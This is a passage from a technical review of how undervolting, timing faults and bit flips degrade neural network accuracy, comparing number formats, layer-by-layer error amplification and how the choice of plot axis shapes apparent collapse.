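Of the networks tested on real chips, the digit-recognition network comes closest to this picture. Its accuracy losses on different boards were roughly proportional to their fault rates, and Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman likewise found that its error rate rose in step with the number of memory faults as the voltage fell. Both relationships therefore seem to hold, at least approximately. But the boards crashed while the network was still working well, so these experiments show only the early part of the curve and no sudden loss of accuracy.

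In the experiment with five classifiers, Salami, Onural and colleagues measured the collapse in accuracy but not the number of timing faults behind it. That number can't be inferred from the exponential growth measured in memory cells, because a circuit that misses a deadline fails for a different reason from a cell that flips when read. The number of faults could have risen sharply, or a moderate number of faults could have become much more damaging, and either would produce the same accuracy curve.

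Memory faults can also make accuracy collapse, as a chip built by Kim and colleagues shows. The first bits in its 9-kilobyte memory failed at 0.53 volts. A small digit-recognition network, trained without faults, was 90.6% accurate at normal voltage, 29.3% at 0.50 volts and 16.0% at 0.46 volts. Accuracy thus fell by about 61 percentage points in the first 30 millivolts below the first failure, and by only 13 in the next 40. The decline would be expected to slow near chance level, where few correct answers remain to lose. The researchers had deliberately chosen compact networks with little spare capacity, which probably made the fall steeper.

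### Slower clocks and warmer chips

If circuits fail because they run out of time, slowing the clock should prevent the failures without any change in voltage. Salami, Onural and colleagues tested this by finding the fastest clock that caused no loss of accuracy at each voltage. It was the full speed of 333 MHz at 570 millivolts and 250 MHz at 560 millivolts. At 540 millivolts, where the classifiers' output had been random at full speed, it was 200 MHz.

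Lengthening the clock period restored full accuracy in the same networks at the same voltage. Memory cells that flip when read would have kept failing at the slower speed, so this is strong evidence that missed timing deadlines caused the collapse.

Simulations of ageing circuits, which slow down much as undervolted ones do, give a similar result. Sarmadi and colleagues simulated a four-layer digit-recognition network at 0.8 volts and varied the ageing on a scale from 0% to 100%. Accuracy fell by 30% at an ageing level of 30%, and by up to 70% at a level of 35%. Lengthening the clock period by less than 3%, from 0.185 to 0.190 nanoseconds, kept accuracy stable until nearly the end of the scale, so the circuits were missing the deadline by very little when the network failed.

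Errors can also increase quickly when only the clock changes. *VeSGA* (2026) describes hardware for a classifier that compares long strings of bits and is not a neural network. In its tests, lowering the voltage caused no errors. Errors first appeared when the clock reached 214 MHz, in a small part of the block that the timing analysis had identified as the slowest. At 230 MHz, 7% faster, most of the results from the same processing unit were wrong. Even then, accuracy on five of the datasets stayed within its normal variation, so a sudden rise in errors doesn't necessarily make a classifier noticeably less accurate.

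Temperature provides another check. Heat normally slows circuits down, but it also lowers the transistors' threshold voltage. When the supply voltage is close to that threshold, the second effect is larger, so warm transistors switch faster. Salami, Onural and colleagues ran one of their classifiers, GoogleNet, at temperatures from 34 to 52°C and found that it was more accurate at the same low voltage when the chip was warmer. At about 50°C and 565 millivolts, GoogleNet lost almost no accuracy. The minimum safe voltage barely changed over this narrow temperature range.

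In the earlier memory tests by Salami, Unsal and Cristal, heating one board from 50 to 80°C cut its fault rate by more than two-thirds, which they also attribute to faster switching. But temperature is weaker evidence than clock speed, because a change in threshold voltage can affect a memory cell's stability as well as its speed.

These checks identify where the faults came from, but they don't measure how much harm each fault did. Exponential growth in faults can make accuracy fall steeply as voltage drops, even in a network that loses accuracy gradually as faults accumulate, but it can't explain a collapse in experiments where researchers choose the number of flipped bits themselves. In the failed copies of the language model OPT-125M, for instance, a single flipped bit caused the collapse, and voltage was not involved.

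## The case that number formats make the loss sudden

One flipped bit can ruin a network's accuracy if it changes a number enough. Most flips do little harm in any format, but in floating-point formats, flipping one of a few bits can turn an ordinary weight into a number larger than any other in the network.

### The same flip in five formats

Float16, a common 16-bit format, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. It represents 0.5 as +1.0 × 2⁻¹. Float16 adds 15 to every exponent to avoid storing negative ones, so the exponent bits of 0.5 hold 14, or 01110 in binary. If the highest of these bits flips, they hold 30 (11110), and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. If the lowest fraction bit flips instead, 0.5 becomes about 0.5005. The first error is about 67 million times as large as the second, although the physical fault is the same.

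Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits and the same range as float32, the ordinary 32-bit format, according to *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats. If the highest exponent bit flips in a bfloat16 value of 0.5, the value becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

An 8-bit integer with a scale of 0.01 stores 0.5 as 50. Flipping its top bit, which counts as −128, changes the 50 to −78, or −0.78. A single flip can change the stored integer by at most 128, which is 1.28 at this scale.

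| Format | Exponent bits | 0.5 after a flip in the lowest bit | 0.5 after a flip in the highest exponent bit (or the top integer bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 0.50000006 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.504 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 0.5005 | 32,768 |
| 8-bit floating point (E4M3) | 4 | 0.5625 | 128 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.78 |

An exponent flip can also shrink a number, if it changes a 1 to a 0. Shrinking a weight almost to zero does about as much harm as deleting it. But the highest exponent bit is 1 only in numbers of magnitude 2 or more, and trained weights are rarely that large. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, studied networks that label every pixel of a driving scene. More than 99.9% of the weights and other learned numbers had a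 magnitude below 2, so a flip in the highest exponent bit nearly always made them larger.

If a number's magnitude is at least 1 but less than 2, flipping its highest exponent bit sets all its exponent bits to 1. Float16, bfloat16 and float32 reserve that pattern for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

### The average error in a neuron's total

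Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculated how far random flips in the weights move a neuron's total. Let y be the correct total and y′ the total after the flips, and suppose that each bit flips independently with probability p. For weights stored as B-bit integers, the expected value of the squared error (y′ − y)² has two terms. The main one, the variance term, is

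p(1 − p) · (4ᴮ − 1)/3 · ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the neuron's inputs. It appears in the formula because a larger input magnifies any error in its weight. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of an event with probability p, and is almost equal to p when faults are rare. The middle factor is the sum of the squared changes in the weight from flipping each bit. Flipping bit k changes the weight by 2ᵏ, so the squared change is 4ᵏ, and 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4ᴮ⁻¹ equals (4ᴮ − 1)/3. For eight bits the sum is 21,845, and the top bit alone contributes 16,384, or three-quarters of it.

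The other term, p²(Σ xᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))², comes from errors that don't cancel. Random flips lower positive weights on average and raise negative ones, so they shift the total in a consistent direction. Because this term is proportional to p², it matters little at low fault rates.

In floating point, a flip in exponent bit j, counting up from zero, multiplies the number by 2^(2ʲ) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the five exponent bits of float16, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. bfloat16 has three more exponent bits, with factors of about 4 billion, 2 × 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10³⁸. Each additional exponent bit squares the largest factor. A flip in a fraction bit changes the number by at most half its size.

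A neuron with 1,000 inputs of 1 and 1,000 weights of 0.5 should have a weighted sum of 500. At a bit error rate of one in 100,000, the root-mean-square error in that sum is about 0.15 with 8-bit integers at a scale of 0.01, and about 3,300 with float16.

With float16, about 99% of such neurons have no flip in a highest exponent bit, and their totals are almost exactly right. The other 1% are wrong by more than 32,000, so the float16 figure doesn't describe any actual neuron. With bfloat16, the typical error rises to about 10³⁷, but the share of damaged neurons is still 1%, and an error of 32,000 in a total of 500 may already ruin the result. Expected squared error therefore exaggerates the practical difference between floating-point formats.

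The derivation also excludes infinities and NaNs, because a single one would make the average meaningless. Bacellar and colleagues assume that flips are independent, which they present as a first approximation because real faults can cluster.

### One scale for many weights

Most quantised networks depend on a few numbers that many weights share. Bacellar and colleagues write the real value of a weight as

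ŵ = S(w − Z)

where w is the stored integer, S is the scale, usually a floating-point number, and Z is an integer offset called the zero-point. A whole layer often shares one S and one Z. A flip in w damages one weight. A flip in an exponent bit of S multiplies or divides every weight in the layer. A flip in Z moves every weight by the same amount in the same direction, so the errors can't cancel in the way that independent errors do.

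Random flips rarely hit a layer's shared scale or zero-point because these values take up so few bits. A layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point has roughly 8 million bits, of which only 40 are shared. About one random flip in 200,000 lands in those 40 bits.

Some newer formats share each scale among far fewer numbers. *Golden Ruler* describes MXFP4, in which 32 four-bit numbers share one 8-bit scale, and NVFP4, in which 16 four-bit numbers share one. The scale accounts for one stored bit in 17 in MXFP4 and one in 9 in NVFP4, so faults affect it much more often, but each fault damages only 32 or 16 numbers. All eight bits of an MXFP4 scale are exponent bits, so one flip can multiply a block by up to about 10³⁸. An NVFP4 scale has only four exponent bits, which limits the factor to 256.

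Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, injected faults into a simulated chip that uses *block floating point*, in which a group of numbers shares one exponent. When the faults were in memory, flips in the exponents caused most of the failures, and flips in the other digits rarely caused any.

During calculation, however, flips in the other digits could also do serious damage. The chip shifts the numbers in a block to match the shared exponent, which often leaves a row of zeros at the front of the result. It later counts those zeros to work out the final exponent. If the first of ten leading zeros flips to 1, the count drops from ten to zero, the exponent comes out ten too high, and the result is about a thousand times too large.

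### Accuracy by bit position

Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, tested 16 models one bit position at a time. For the language model Llama-3 8B in float16, they flipped the chosen bit in 1% of the activations they targeted. The model's perplexity was 6.64 without faults. It rose to 6.81 when they flipped the lowest exponent bit, which changes a number by a factor of 2, to 7.01 for the next bit up (a factor of 4), and to 98.6 for the one after that (a factor of 16). The model therefore tolerated many activations that were wrong by a factor of 4, but not the same number wrong by a factor of 16.

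The direction of the change mattered too. When Mubarik and colleagues forced the lowest exponent bit to 1 in 5% of the values, perplexity rose 30-fold. Forcing the same bit to 0 did no harm at any of the rates they tested.

Flipping the highest exponent bit in 1% of the values barely reduced the accuracy of BERT, a small language model that Mubarik and colleagues tested on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy fell from 92.43% without faults to 91.86%, a difference of about five reviews out of 872, so flipping a bit that can cause an enormous error doesn't always cause a wrong answer. This result doesn't support their claim that the step from tolerable to catastrophic is a feature of every model in this comparison.

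Mubarik and colleagues compared bit flips with ordinary random noise in an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to separate the effect of the errors' size from that of their total amount. They set the two disturbances to the same variance, so the noise made small changes to many numbers and the flips made large changes to a few. Image quality was 28 to 40 decibels worse with the flips, which corresponds to a squared pixel error roughly 600 to 10,000 times as large. This is good evidence that a few very large errors do more harm than many small ones with the same average square, and another reason to distrust expected squared error as a guide to accuracy.

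Huang and colleagues found that harm was similarly concentrated in float16 language models. When they flipped the highest exponent bit of an activation while the model Phi was processing the prompt, Phi's accuracy on the BoolQ reading questions fell from 84.00% to 62.79%. For the other bit positions, they report accuracies of 80.46% to 92.89%. The upper figure is probably a misprint, because a random fault is very unlikely to raise accuracy by almost nine points.

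In the same study, flips at random bit positions lowered Phi's accuracy at this stage by 1.29 points, to 82.71%. One random flip in 16 hits the highest exponent bit, where a flip lowers accuracy by 21.21 points. Averaged over all 16 positions, that is a loss of 1.33 points. This one bit can therefore account for the entire average loss, and flips in the other 15 positions must have done almost no harm on average.

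An earlier survey supports this. In 2019, Hong and colleagues estimated that about half of the weights in their 32-bit image classifiers had at least one bit that would lower accuracy by more than a tenth if flipped.

All of this depends on faults reaching the high exponent bits, which they seldom did on the undervolted GPU that Omidi and colleagues tested.

### Why rankings of formats disagree

Huang and colleagues report that language models recover from a bit flip best when they use quantised integers, followed in order by float16, float32 and bfloat16. They attribute bfloat16's poor result to its larger exponent field and propose switching the most vulnerable layers to 8-bit integers.

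Float32 probably did better than bfloat16 because Huang and colleagues flip exactly one bit per trial. The size of the exponent field can't explain the difference, since both formats have the same number of exponent bits. But a random flip hits the highest exponent bit once in 32 times in float32, compared with once in 16 in bfloat16. The extra bits in float32 are fraction bits, and flipping most of them is harmless. If each bit had the same probability of flipping, a float32 network would have twice as many flips, and its advantage would disappear.

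Float16 and bfloat16 have the same number of bits, so the size of the worst error probably explains the difference between them. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.0001 gives about 6.6 in float16, which a network might tolerate, but about 3 × 10³⁴ in bfloat16.

Bacellar and colleagues set a bit error rate instead of a number of flips, and ran about 100 trials at each rate. They tested small networks, most with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons, on recognising digits, clothing and spoken keywords and on detecting faulty machines by sound. Float32 and float16 networks both fell to chance level at a rate of around 10⁻⁵, while networks with *binary* weights, which can only be +1 or −1, remained usable up to about 10⁻³.

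Float32 and float16 failed at about the same rate, which makes sense if flips in the highest exponent bit cause the collapse. A digit classifier of this size has about 200,000 weights, each with one such bit in either format. At a flip rate of 10⁻⁵, an average of two of these bits flip in each copy of the network, so most copies have at least one flipped. The resulting errors are far larger in float32, but this makes little difference once an error is large enough to ruin the network.

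Tyagi and colleagues found yet another order of resilience when they simulated permanent faults during the training of language models. An 8-bit floating-point format was the most resilient, followed by bfloat16 and then float16. This reverses the order that Huang and colleagues found for the two 16-bit formats. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that the wide range of bfloat16 reduces the worst effect of a flip, but one flip can multiply a value by about 10³⁸ in bfloat16 and by at most 65,536 in float16. A more plausible explanation is that float16 can't represent anything above 65,504, so moderately large errors during training turn into infinities more often. The experiment doesn't establish this, and a ranking from training may not apply to a network that has finished training.

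Bacellar and colleagues also tested networks without numerical weights. Each unit is a small table of bits, and its inputs select which bit to read. A flipped bit changes the output for only one combination of inputs, and only between 0 and 1. These networks lost about 2% accuracy when a tenth of their bits were wrong, and 8% when a fifth were. Ordinary convolutional networks with floating-point weights, tested on the same tasks, were already at chance level when one bit in a hundred was wrong. This supports the idea that limiting the effect of each error prevents an early collapse, although the table networks also have few connections per unit and few layers, unlike the convolutional networks.

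### Whether fewer bits are safer

Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes a network more resilient, and that this holds among integer formats too. Salami, Onural and colleagues found the opposite on real hardware in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*. They ran the image classifier VGGNet at every integer width from 8 bits down to 4 while lowering the supply voltage. The versions with fewer than 8 bits lost somewhat more accuracy at low voltage than the 8-bit version. They report results only for VGGNet but write that their other networks behaved similarly.

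Bacellar and colleagues flipped stored bits at a known rate, but Salami, Onural and colleagues set the voltage and didn't count the resulting timing faults, so the 4-bit and 8-bit networks may have had different numbers of errors at the same voltage. A timing fault can also corrupt a running total, whose size doesn't depend only on the width of the weights.

The simulations and the FPGA experiment also compare different formats. The largest gap in the simulations is between floating-point and binary networks. The FPGA experiment included neither and only tested whether a narrower integer is better than a wider one, so it doesn't contradict the finding that floating point is fragile.

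The formula for integer weights gives little reason to expect 4-bit weights to be safer than 8-bit weights. Its factor (4ᴮ − 1)/3 is 21,845 for eight bits and 85 for four, but it counts errors in integer steps, and 4-bit integers need much larger steps to cover the same range. If the weights run from −1 to 1, a step is 1/127 with eight bits and 1/7 with four. Multiplying each factor by the square of its step gives 1.35 for eight bits and 1.73 for four, so the 4-bit network has a slightly larger expected squared error at the same bit error rate.

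Stutz and colleagues explain that flipping the top bit of a signed integer changes the weight by about half the range that the format covers, whatever the number of bits. Every weight has exactly one top bit, so the damage from these flips depends on the range. If the largest weight is 1 in one layer and 0.1 in another, a range shared by both layers allows errors of about 1 in each. Giving each layer its own range cuts the largest error in the second layer to about 0.1. Stutz and colleagues found that such choices greatly affected how well a network tolerated flips, even when they hardly affected its accuracy without faults.

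Range also explains a result from Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues. They removed many of the weights from a pixel-labelling network and then converted it from float32 to integers, with 8 bits for each weight and 32 for each bias. The average share of pixels whose label changed after a flip fell from 6.16% to 0.76%. Only the biases remained sensitive, because a flip in a 32-bit integer can change it by as much as 2 billion steps.

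Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* that lower precision narrows the range of possible values but also leaves less room for further error, so its overall effect is hard to predict. VGGNet probably had little room left, since it lost significant accuracy with three bits or fewer even at normal voltage.

Binary weights may tolerate bit flips well for a different reason. Every binary weight is as large as the format allows, so a flip changes it by only twice its own size. In an 8-bit network, many weights are much smaller than the largest one. A weight stored as the integer 1 becomes −127 if its top bit flips, an error 128 times the original weight.

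Using integers doesn't always prevent a collapse. The five image classifiers whose accuracy fell to chance on undervolted boards used 8-bit integers, and so did the copies of OPT-125M that failed after a single flip. A flip in an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps. Unless the flip in OPT-125M landed in a shared scale factor, the rest of the network must have amplified this limited error enough to make the model fail.

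## The case that the network amplifies errors

An error of limited size, like the one that probably ruined some copies of OPT-125M, can do great damage if later layers amplify it.

### How an error passes from one layer to the next

An error in one layer's output becomes part of the next layer's input, where it can grow. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each, and a fault raises one activation in the earlier layer by 1. Every neuron in the later layer multiplies that activation by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, so each neuron's total is off by 0.05. The squared errors add up to 1,000 × 0.05², or 2.5, compared with 1 before. If ReLU outputs zero for half of the neurons with or without the error, the sum falls to 1.25, which is still larger than the original. With weights of 0.04 or −0.04, it would be 0.8, and the layer would have shrunk the error.

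Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, derived this factor for analogue hardware, where every neuron adds a little random noise. If the errors are small and independent, a layer multiplies the average squared error by roughly

g = N × (average squared weight) × (average squared slope of σ)

Here N is the number of neurons feeding the layer, and the slope is how much σ's output changes for a small change in its input. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive totals and 0 for negative ones, so the example above gives 1,000 × 0.0025 × 0.5 = 1.25.

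*Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) gives weight statistics for a trained digit-recognition network with three hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 20 neurons each. The first two factors in the formula multiply to 13.3 for the second hidden layer and 17.0 for the third. In the paper's explanation, noise grows from layer to layer because these products exceed 1, but this leaves out the slope. The network's σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, and its slope never exceeds 1/4. The squared slope is therefore at most 1/16, which reduces g to at most 0.83 and 1.06, so these layers barely amplify small errors.

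### Fifty layers with the same gain

Bacellar and colleagues model a whole network by assuming that g is the same in every layer and that faults in each layer add the same amount of new squared error, v. The expected squared error after layer l is then

Eₗ = g · Eₗ₋₁ + v

If the input is correct, the error after one layer is v. The next layer multiplies this by g and adds its own v, giving gv + v, and the layer after that gives g²v + gv + v. After L layers the total is

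E = v(1 + g + g² + … + gᴸ⁻¹) = v(gᴸ − 1)/(g − 1)

The last expression holds unless g is exactly 1, in which case the total is simply Lv.

| Layers | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4v | 5v | 7.4v |
| 10 | 4.5v | 10v | 26v |
| 25 | 5.0v | 25v | 472v |
| 50 | 5.0v | 50v | about 45,000v |

When g is below 1, old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive, and the total settles at v/(1 − g) however deep the network is. When g is 1, errors neither fade nor grow, so the total rises in proportion to depth. When g is above 1, the total grows exponentially with depth. The total is a sum of squared errors, so the typical error is its square root. After 50 layers, the typical error is about 210 times that of a single layer if g is 1.2, and 7 times if g is 1.

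g also determines where most of the final error comes from. At g = 1.2, the first ten of the 50 layers contribute 84% of it, because their errors are amplified the most. At g = 0.8, the last ten contribute 89%. Language models look more like the second case, since Huang and colleagues found that computation faults in the last few layers did the most harm.

Bacellar and colleagues flipped bits in networks with one to six layers. Deeper networks lost accuracy at lower bit error rates, which they describe as an "error avalanche". But six layers are too few to tell exponential growth from linear growth. For six layers, the formula gives 6v at g = 1 and 9.9v at g = 1.2. Deeper networks also have more weights for faults to hit.

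### Large errors and the activation function

A single g can't describe large errors, because activation functions affect them differently from small ones. ReLU, for example, limits large negative errors but not large positive ones. Suppose a neuron's correct total is 3. If an error adds 1,000, ReLU outputs 1,003 and the whole error passes to the next layer. If an error subtracts 1,000, ReLU outputs 0, which is off by only 3.

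A function that levels off at both ends, or *saturates*, limits both positive and negative errors. The sigmoid turns a total of 3 into 0.95 and a total of 1,003 into almost exactly 1, so an error of 1,000 shrinks to 0.05. No error in the total can change the sigmoid's output by more than 1. In tests by Bacellar and colleagues, networks with ReLU failed at the lowest bit error rates. The most resilient networks used a step function, whose output depends only on whether the total is positive or negative.

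A steep saturating function can still amplify small errors. Semenova and colleagues simulated a 12-layer network with an S-shaped function of adjustable steepness. Noise did not build up when the function's maximum slope was 1 or less. With a maximum slope of 1.5, the noise grew quickly over the first few layers, then more slowly, and then levelled off. A constant gain would have kept multiplying the noise at every layer, but the neurons' outputs had to stay between 0 and 1. In such a network, exponential growth can describe only the early stage, when errors are small compared with that range.

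Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared activation functions in their network for labelling driving scenes. Before compression, a single bit flip changed the labels of 4.21% of pixels on average with ReLU, 2.55% with the sigmoid, and 2.30% with a simplified sigmoid made of straight-line segments.

Their results for the highest exponent bit show where the improvement came from. Flipping this bit in a weight of magnitude between 1 and 2 produces an infinity or a NaN, and a NaN passes through a sigmoid unchanged. In the sigmoid network, 14.48% of the weights and other learned parameters were in that range, and flipping the bit changed 17.85% of pixels on average. In the ReLU network, only 8.12% were in that range, but the flip changed 35.45% of pixels. If invalid values ruin nearly the whole image, they account for most of the damage in the sigmoid network. Most of the damage in the ReLU network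 would then have come from huge but valid numbers, which a sigmoid can limit.

Saturation also doesn't reduce an error that arises after σ. In a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer, Maksimov and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to the sigmoid's outputs, and accuracy fell from about 94% to 31.6%. The same noise did much less harm when they added it to the sigmoid's inputs. Saturation can dampen the error from a faulty weight or multiplier because that error arises before σ, but it can't dampen a flip in a stored activation, which occurs after σ.

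### Random and systematic errors in wide layers

A neuron with more inputs adds up more errors. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Systematic errors tend to have the same sign, so their total grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 makes the typical total random error 10 times as large and the total systematic error 100 times as large.

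If a layer's signal grows in proportion to its number of inputs, n, as Bacellar and colleagues assume, then widening the layer doesn't change the ratio of signal to systematic error, because that error also grows in proportion to n. Random errors become smaller relative to the signal. Bacellar and colleagues conclude that very wide layers have a worse ratio of signal to error, but they treat systematic error as growing with n², which is how the squared error grows.

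Their experiment does show wide networks failing sooner. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy, while one with 64 lost little. They attribute this to systematic errors, but those are too small at that rate to explain it. For a neuron with n inputs, if each flip changes a product by D, the random part of the squared error is about npD², where p is the flip rate, and the systematic part is at most (npD)². The systematic part is therefore at most np times the random part, or about 1% for 1,024 inputs. A simpler explanation is that the wide network has more weights, about 813,000 compared with about 51,000, so more flips hit a highest exponent bit. The average is about eight in the wide network and 0.5 in the narrow one.

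Maksimov and colleagues found that networks with wider hidden layers were more robust to noise of a fixed size in every neuron, and they attribute this to averaging. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) adds that the noise must differ from neuron to neuron, because averaging can't remove an error that all the neurons share.

Errors shared by many neurons can matter even when positive and negative weights nearly cancel. In the widest network that Maksimov and colleagues trained, 350 neurons fed the second hidden layer through weights that averaged −0.0124. Independent noise with a variance of 1 in each neuron would give each weighted sum in that layer a variance of 8.9. If the neurons all had the same noise, the variance would be about 19, or (350 × 0.0124)², under the approximation that Semenova and colleagues use.

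An error that starts in one neuron reaches every neuron in the next layer, so those neurons share it. This may be why Maksimov and colleagues found noise after the sigmoid more harmful in earlier layers, even though the gains in their 20-neuron layers were close to or below 1. The sharing also makes the assumption of independent errors behind g less accurate with every layer.

### Networks without a uniform gain

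Real layers have different gains, and a few that shrink errors can offset others that amplify them. If layers with gains of 1.2 and 0.8 alternate, each pair multiplies an error from earlier layers by 0.96, so the error slowly shrinks.

Normalisation and residual connections together change how error grows with depth. *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2018) analysed how small disturbances travel through networks with random weights, before any training. In networks without residual connections, the effects of successive layers multiply. As depth increased, either the differences between inputs disappeared or noise grew exponentially relative to the signal. Normalisation alone did not prevent this. With both normalisation and residual connections, growth followed a power of the depth instead. If error grows with the square of depth, for example, going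 from 25 to 50 layers multiplies it by 4, whereas growth of g = 1.2 per layer multiplies it by almost 100.

A residual layer outputs x + f(x), its input plus a correction, so an error e in x reaches the output as e plus any change it causes in f(x). In *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, Baek (2025) uses this to calculate an upper limit on the effect of rounding errors in *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. If f can magnify a small error by at most a factor of ρ, the layer multiplies the error by at most 1 + ρ. Baek bounds the total error by multiplying the error that arises in each layer by the factors for all later layers, then adding the results.

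An error in the first of 50 layers can grow at most 11-fold by the end when ρ is 0.05, and at most about 7,600-fold when ρ is 0.2. (These factors apply to the error itself, so the corresponding values of g are their squares.) Residual connections thus reduce amplification only if the corrections respond weakly to errors. These connections also carry the original error forward, and Ko and colleagues suggest that this helps extreme values spread through language models.

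Baek tested the theory on GPT-2, a small language model, by comparing the model's low-precision output with a more precise calculation. In 17 of 18 runs, an estimate that included the later layers' factors predicted the difference better than one without them. Later layers seem to affect how much an error matters, at least for rounding errors. The theory assumes tiny errors, so it can't be applied directly to a bit flip that multiplies an activation by 65,536.

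A modest uniform gain would not explain the collapse of OPT-125M either. The model has only 12 layers, so at g = 1.2 an error in the first layer would be only 2.7 times as large after the last. For the error to grow 1,000-fold, the gain would have to be about 3.5 in every layer, or far higher in one or two places.

### Wrong tokens as new input

Language models can also spread an error through the tokens they choose, regardless of any layer's gain. At each step the model assigns a score to every possible token, chooses one, and uses it as input for the next step. If a brief fault changes the scores but not the choice, the next step receives the correct token. Some of the error may remain in the key-value cache, but Huang and colleagues found that generation otherwise continues normally.

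If a fault changes which token the model chooses, every later step receives the wrong token as input. Suppose a fault makes a model write "12 × 4 = 46" while solving a maths problem. Even if the hardware works perfectly from then on, the model will probably use 46 in the rest of its solution. It may also correct the mistake, so a wrong token doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues measured this by injecting faults at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 while the model Phi solved maths problems from GSM8K and wrote programs for HumanEval. The model was less likely to recover from faults at early steps, and faults in weights did slightly more harm than faults in computation. The researchers suggest that early tokens often set the direction of a solution and later ones fill in the details.

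They then took a single GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from step 4 to step 64. At most steps, nearly all the answers were correct, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10%. Other problems showed the same pattern. Huang and colleagues think the sensitive steps produce tokens that the reasoning depends on, such as numbers used in a calculation, but did not test this. They also kept the fault's location and bit fixed, so a different fault might have revealed different sensitive steps.

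Most faults don't cause this chain of errors. When Huang and colleagues injected a computation fault at a random step after the first token, average accuracy across their three models fell from 61.22% to 60.47% on GSM8K and from 42.43% to 41.99% on HumanEval.

### Growth with depth and growth with the number of faults

Amplification makes each fault more harmful, but it doesn't by itself make the harm grow exponentially as faults accumulate. In the formula for 50 layers, only v depends on the fault rate. At low rates v is proportional to the rate, so doubling the number of faults doubles the squared error, whether the network multiplies v by 5, 50 or 45,000. The exponential growth is with depth, which is fixed in a trained network.

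A network with g = 1.2 would reach a given squared error at a fault rate about 900 times lower than a network with g = 1 would. Amplification can therefore explain why a deep network fails at a low fault rate, but not why its accuracy falls over a narrow range of rates.

Theoretical limits on the damage have the same structure. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) derives the largest output error that a given number of failed neurons in one layer can cause. This limit is a product that includes the number of failures once, but includes the steepest slope of the activation function σ, the largest weight and the number of working neurons again for every layer the error still has to cross. The limit therefore grows exponentially with the remaining depth but in proportion to the number of failures. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) finds that the error also grows exponentially with depth in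 the average case.

Wrong tokens don't make the accuracy loss accelerate either. If each fault independently has a 10% chance of ruining an answer, one fault per answer ruins 10% of answers, two ruin 19% and ten ruin 65%. Each additional fault lowers accuracy by less than the one before, because some of the answers it would have ruined are already wrong.

Faults can multiply each other's effects when they hit the same path. Suppose an activation passes through two successive weights of 0.5, which together multiply it by 0.25. If a flip makes one of the weights 16 times as large, the path multiplies the activation by 4. If flips do this to both weights, the path multiplies it by 64. The error would grow exponentially with the number of such faults along the path.

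Random flips seldom line up this way. If 1,000 neurons lie between two fully connected layers of weights, two random flips, one in each layer, affect the same neuron only once in 1,000 cases. The experiments by Chai and colleagues also showed no sign of such compounding, since the share of runs that survived eight flips was almost exactly what independent faults would produce.

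## What shape the loss takes when measured against the fault rate

How sudden a loss of accuracy looks depends partly on the graph's horizontal axis. Researchers plot accuracy against supply voltage, the fault rate (here the bit error rate, p) or the logarithm of the fault rate. The same measurements can form a straight line on one of these plots and a sudden drop on another.

### One loss on three plots

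The accuracy of the invented classifier in the voltage example started at 90% and fell in exact proportion to the number of faults until it reached the chance level of 10%. A plot of its accuracy against the fault rate on a linear axis is a straight line sloping down to that level.

On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the fault rate by ten, the same line looks flat for most of the width and then drops by 70 points in the last step. If x = log₁₀ p, a loss of a · p becomes a · 10ˣ, so the plotted curve is exponential even though every fault does the same harm.

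A voltage plot has much the same shape, because equal steps in voltage also multiply the fault rate by roughly equal factors.

In a talk, Stutz and colleagues use both kinds of plot. One slide shows the bit error rate rising as the voltage drops. A later one shows classification mistakes against the logarithm of the bit error rate, with the warning "Axis changed!" Its vertical axis stops at 8% mistakes, so when a curve leaves the top of the plot, the network is still right 92% of the time.

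A linear axis can also mislead if it covers too wide a range of fault rates. If a network's accuracy has fully collapsed by a fault rate of 10⁻⁸, an axis from 0 to 10⁻⁴ squeezes the whole decline into the first ten-thousandth of its width.

### Proportional loss, single hits and crossed margins

In the simplest model, the loss is a · p until accuracy reaches chance level. Twice as many faults do twice the damage.

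A single-hit model assumes that H of the network's bits are harmful, meaning that a flip in any one of them ruins the network, and that all other flips do nothing. A copy of the network survives if none of those H bits flips. The probability of that is (1 − p)ᴴ, which is very close to e^(−Hp) when p is small, so the share of ruined copies is

1 − e^(−Hp)

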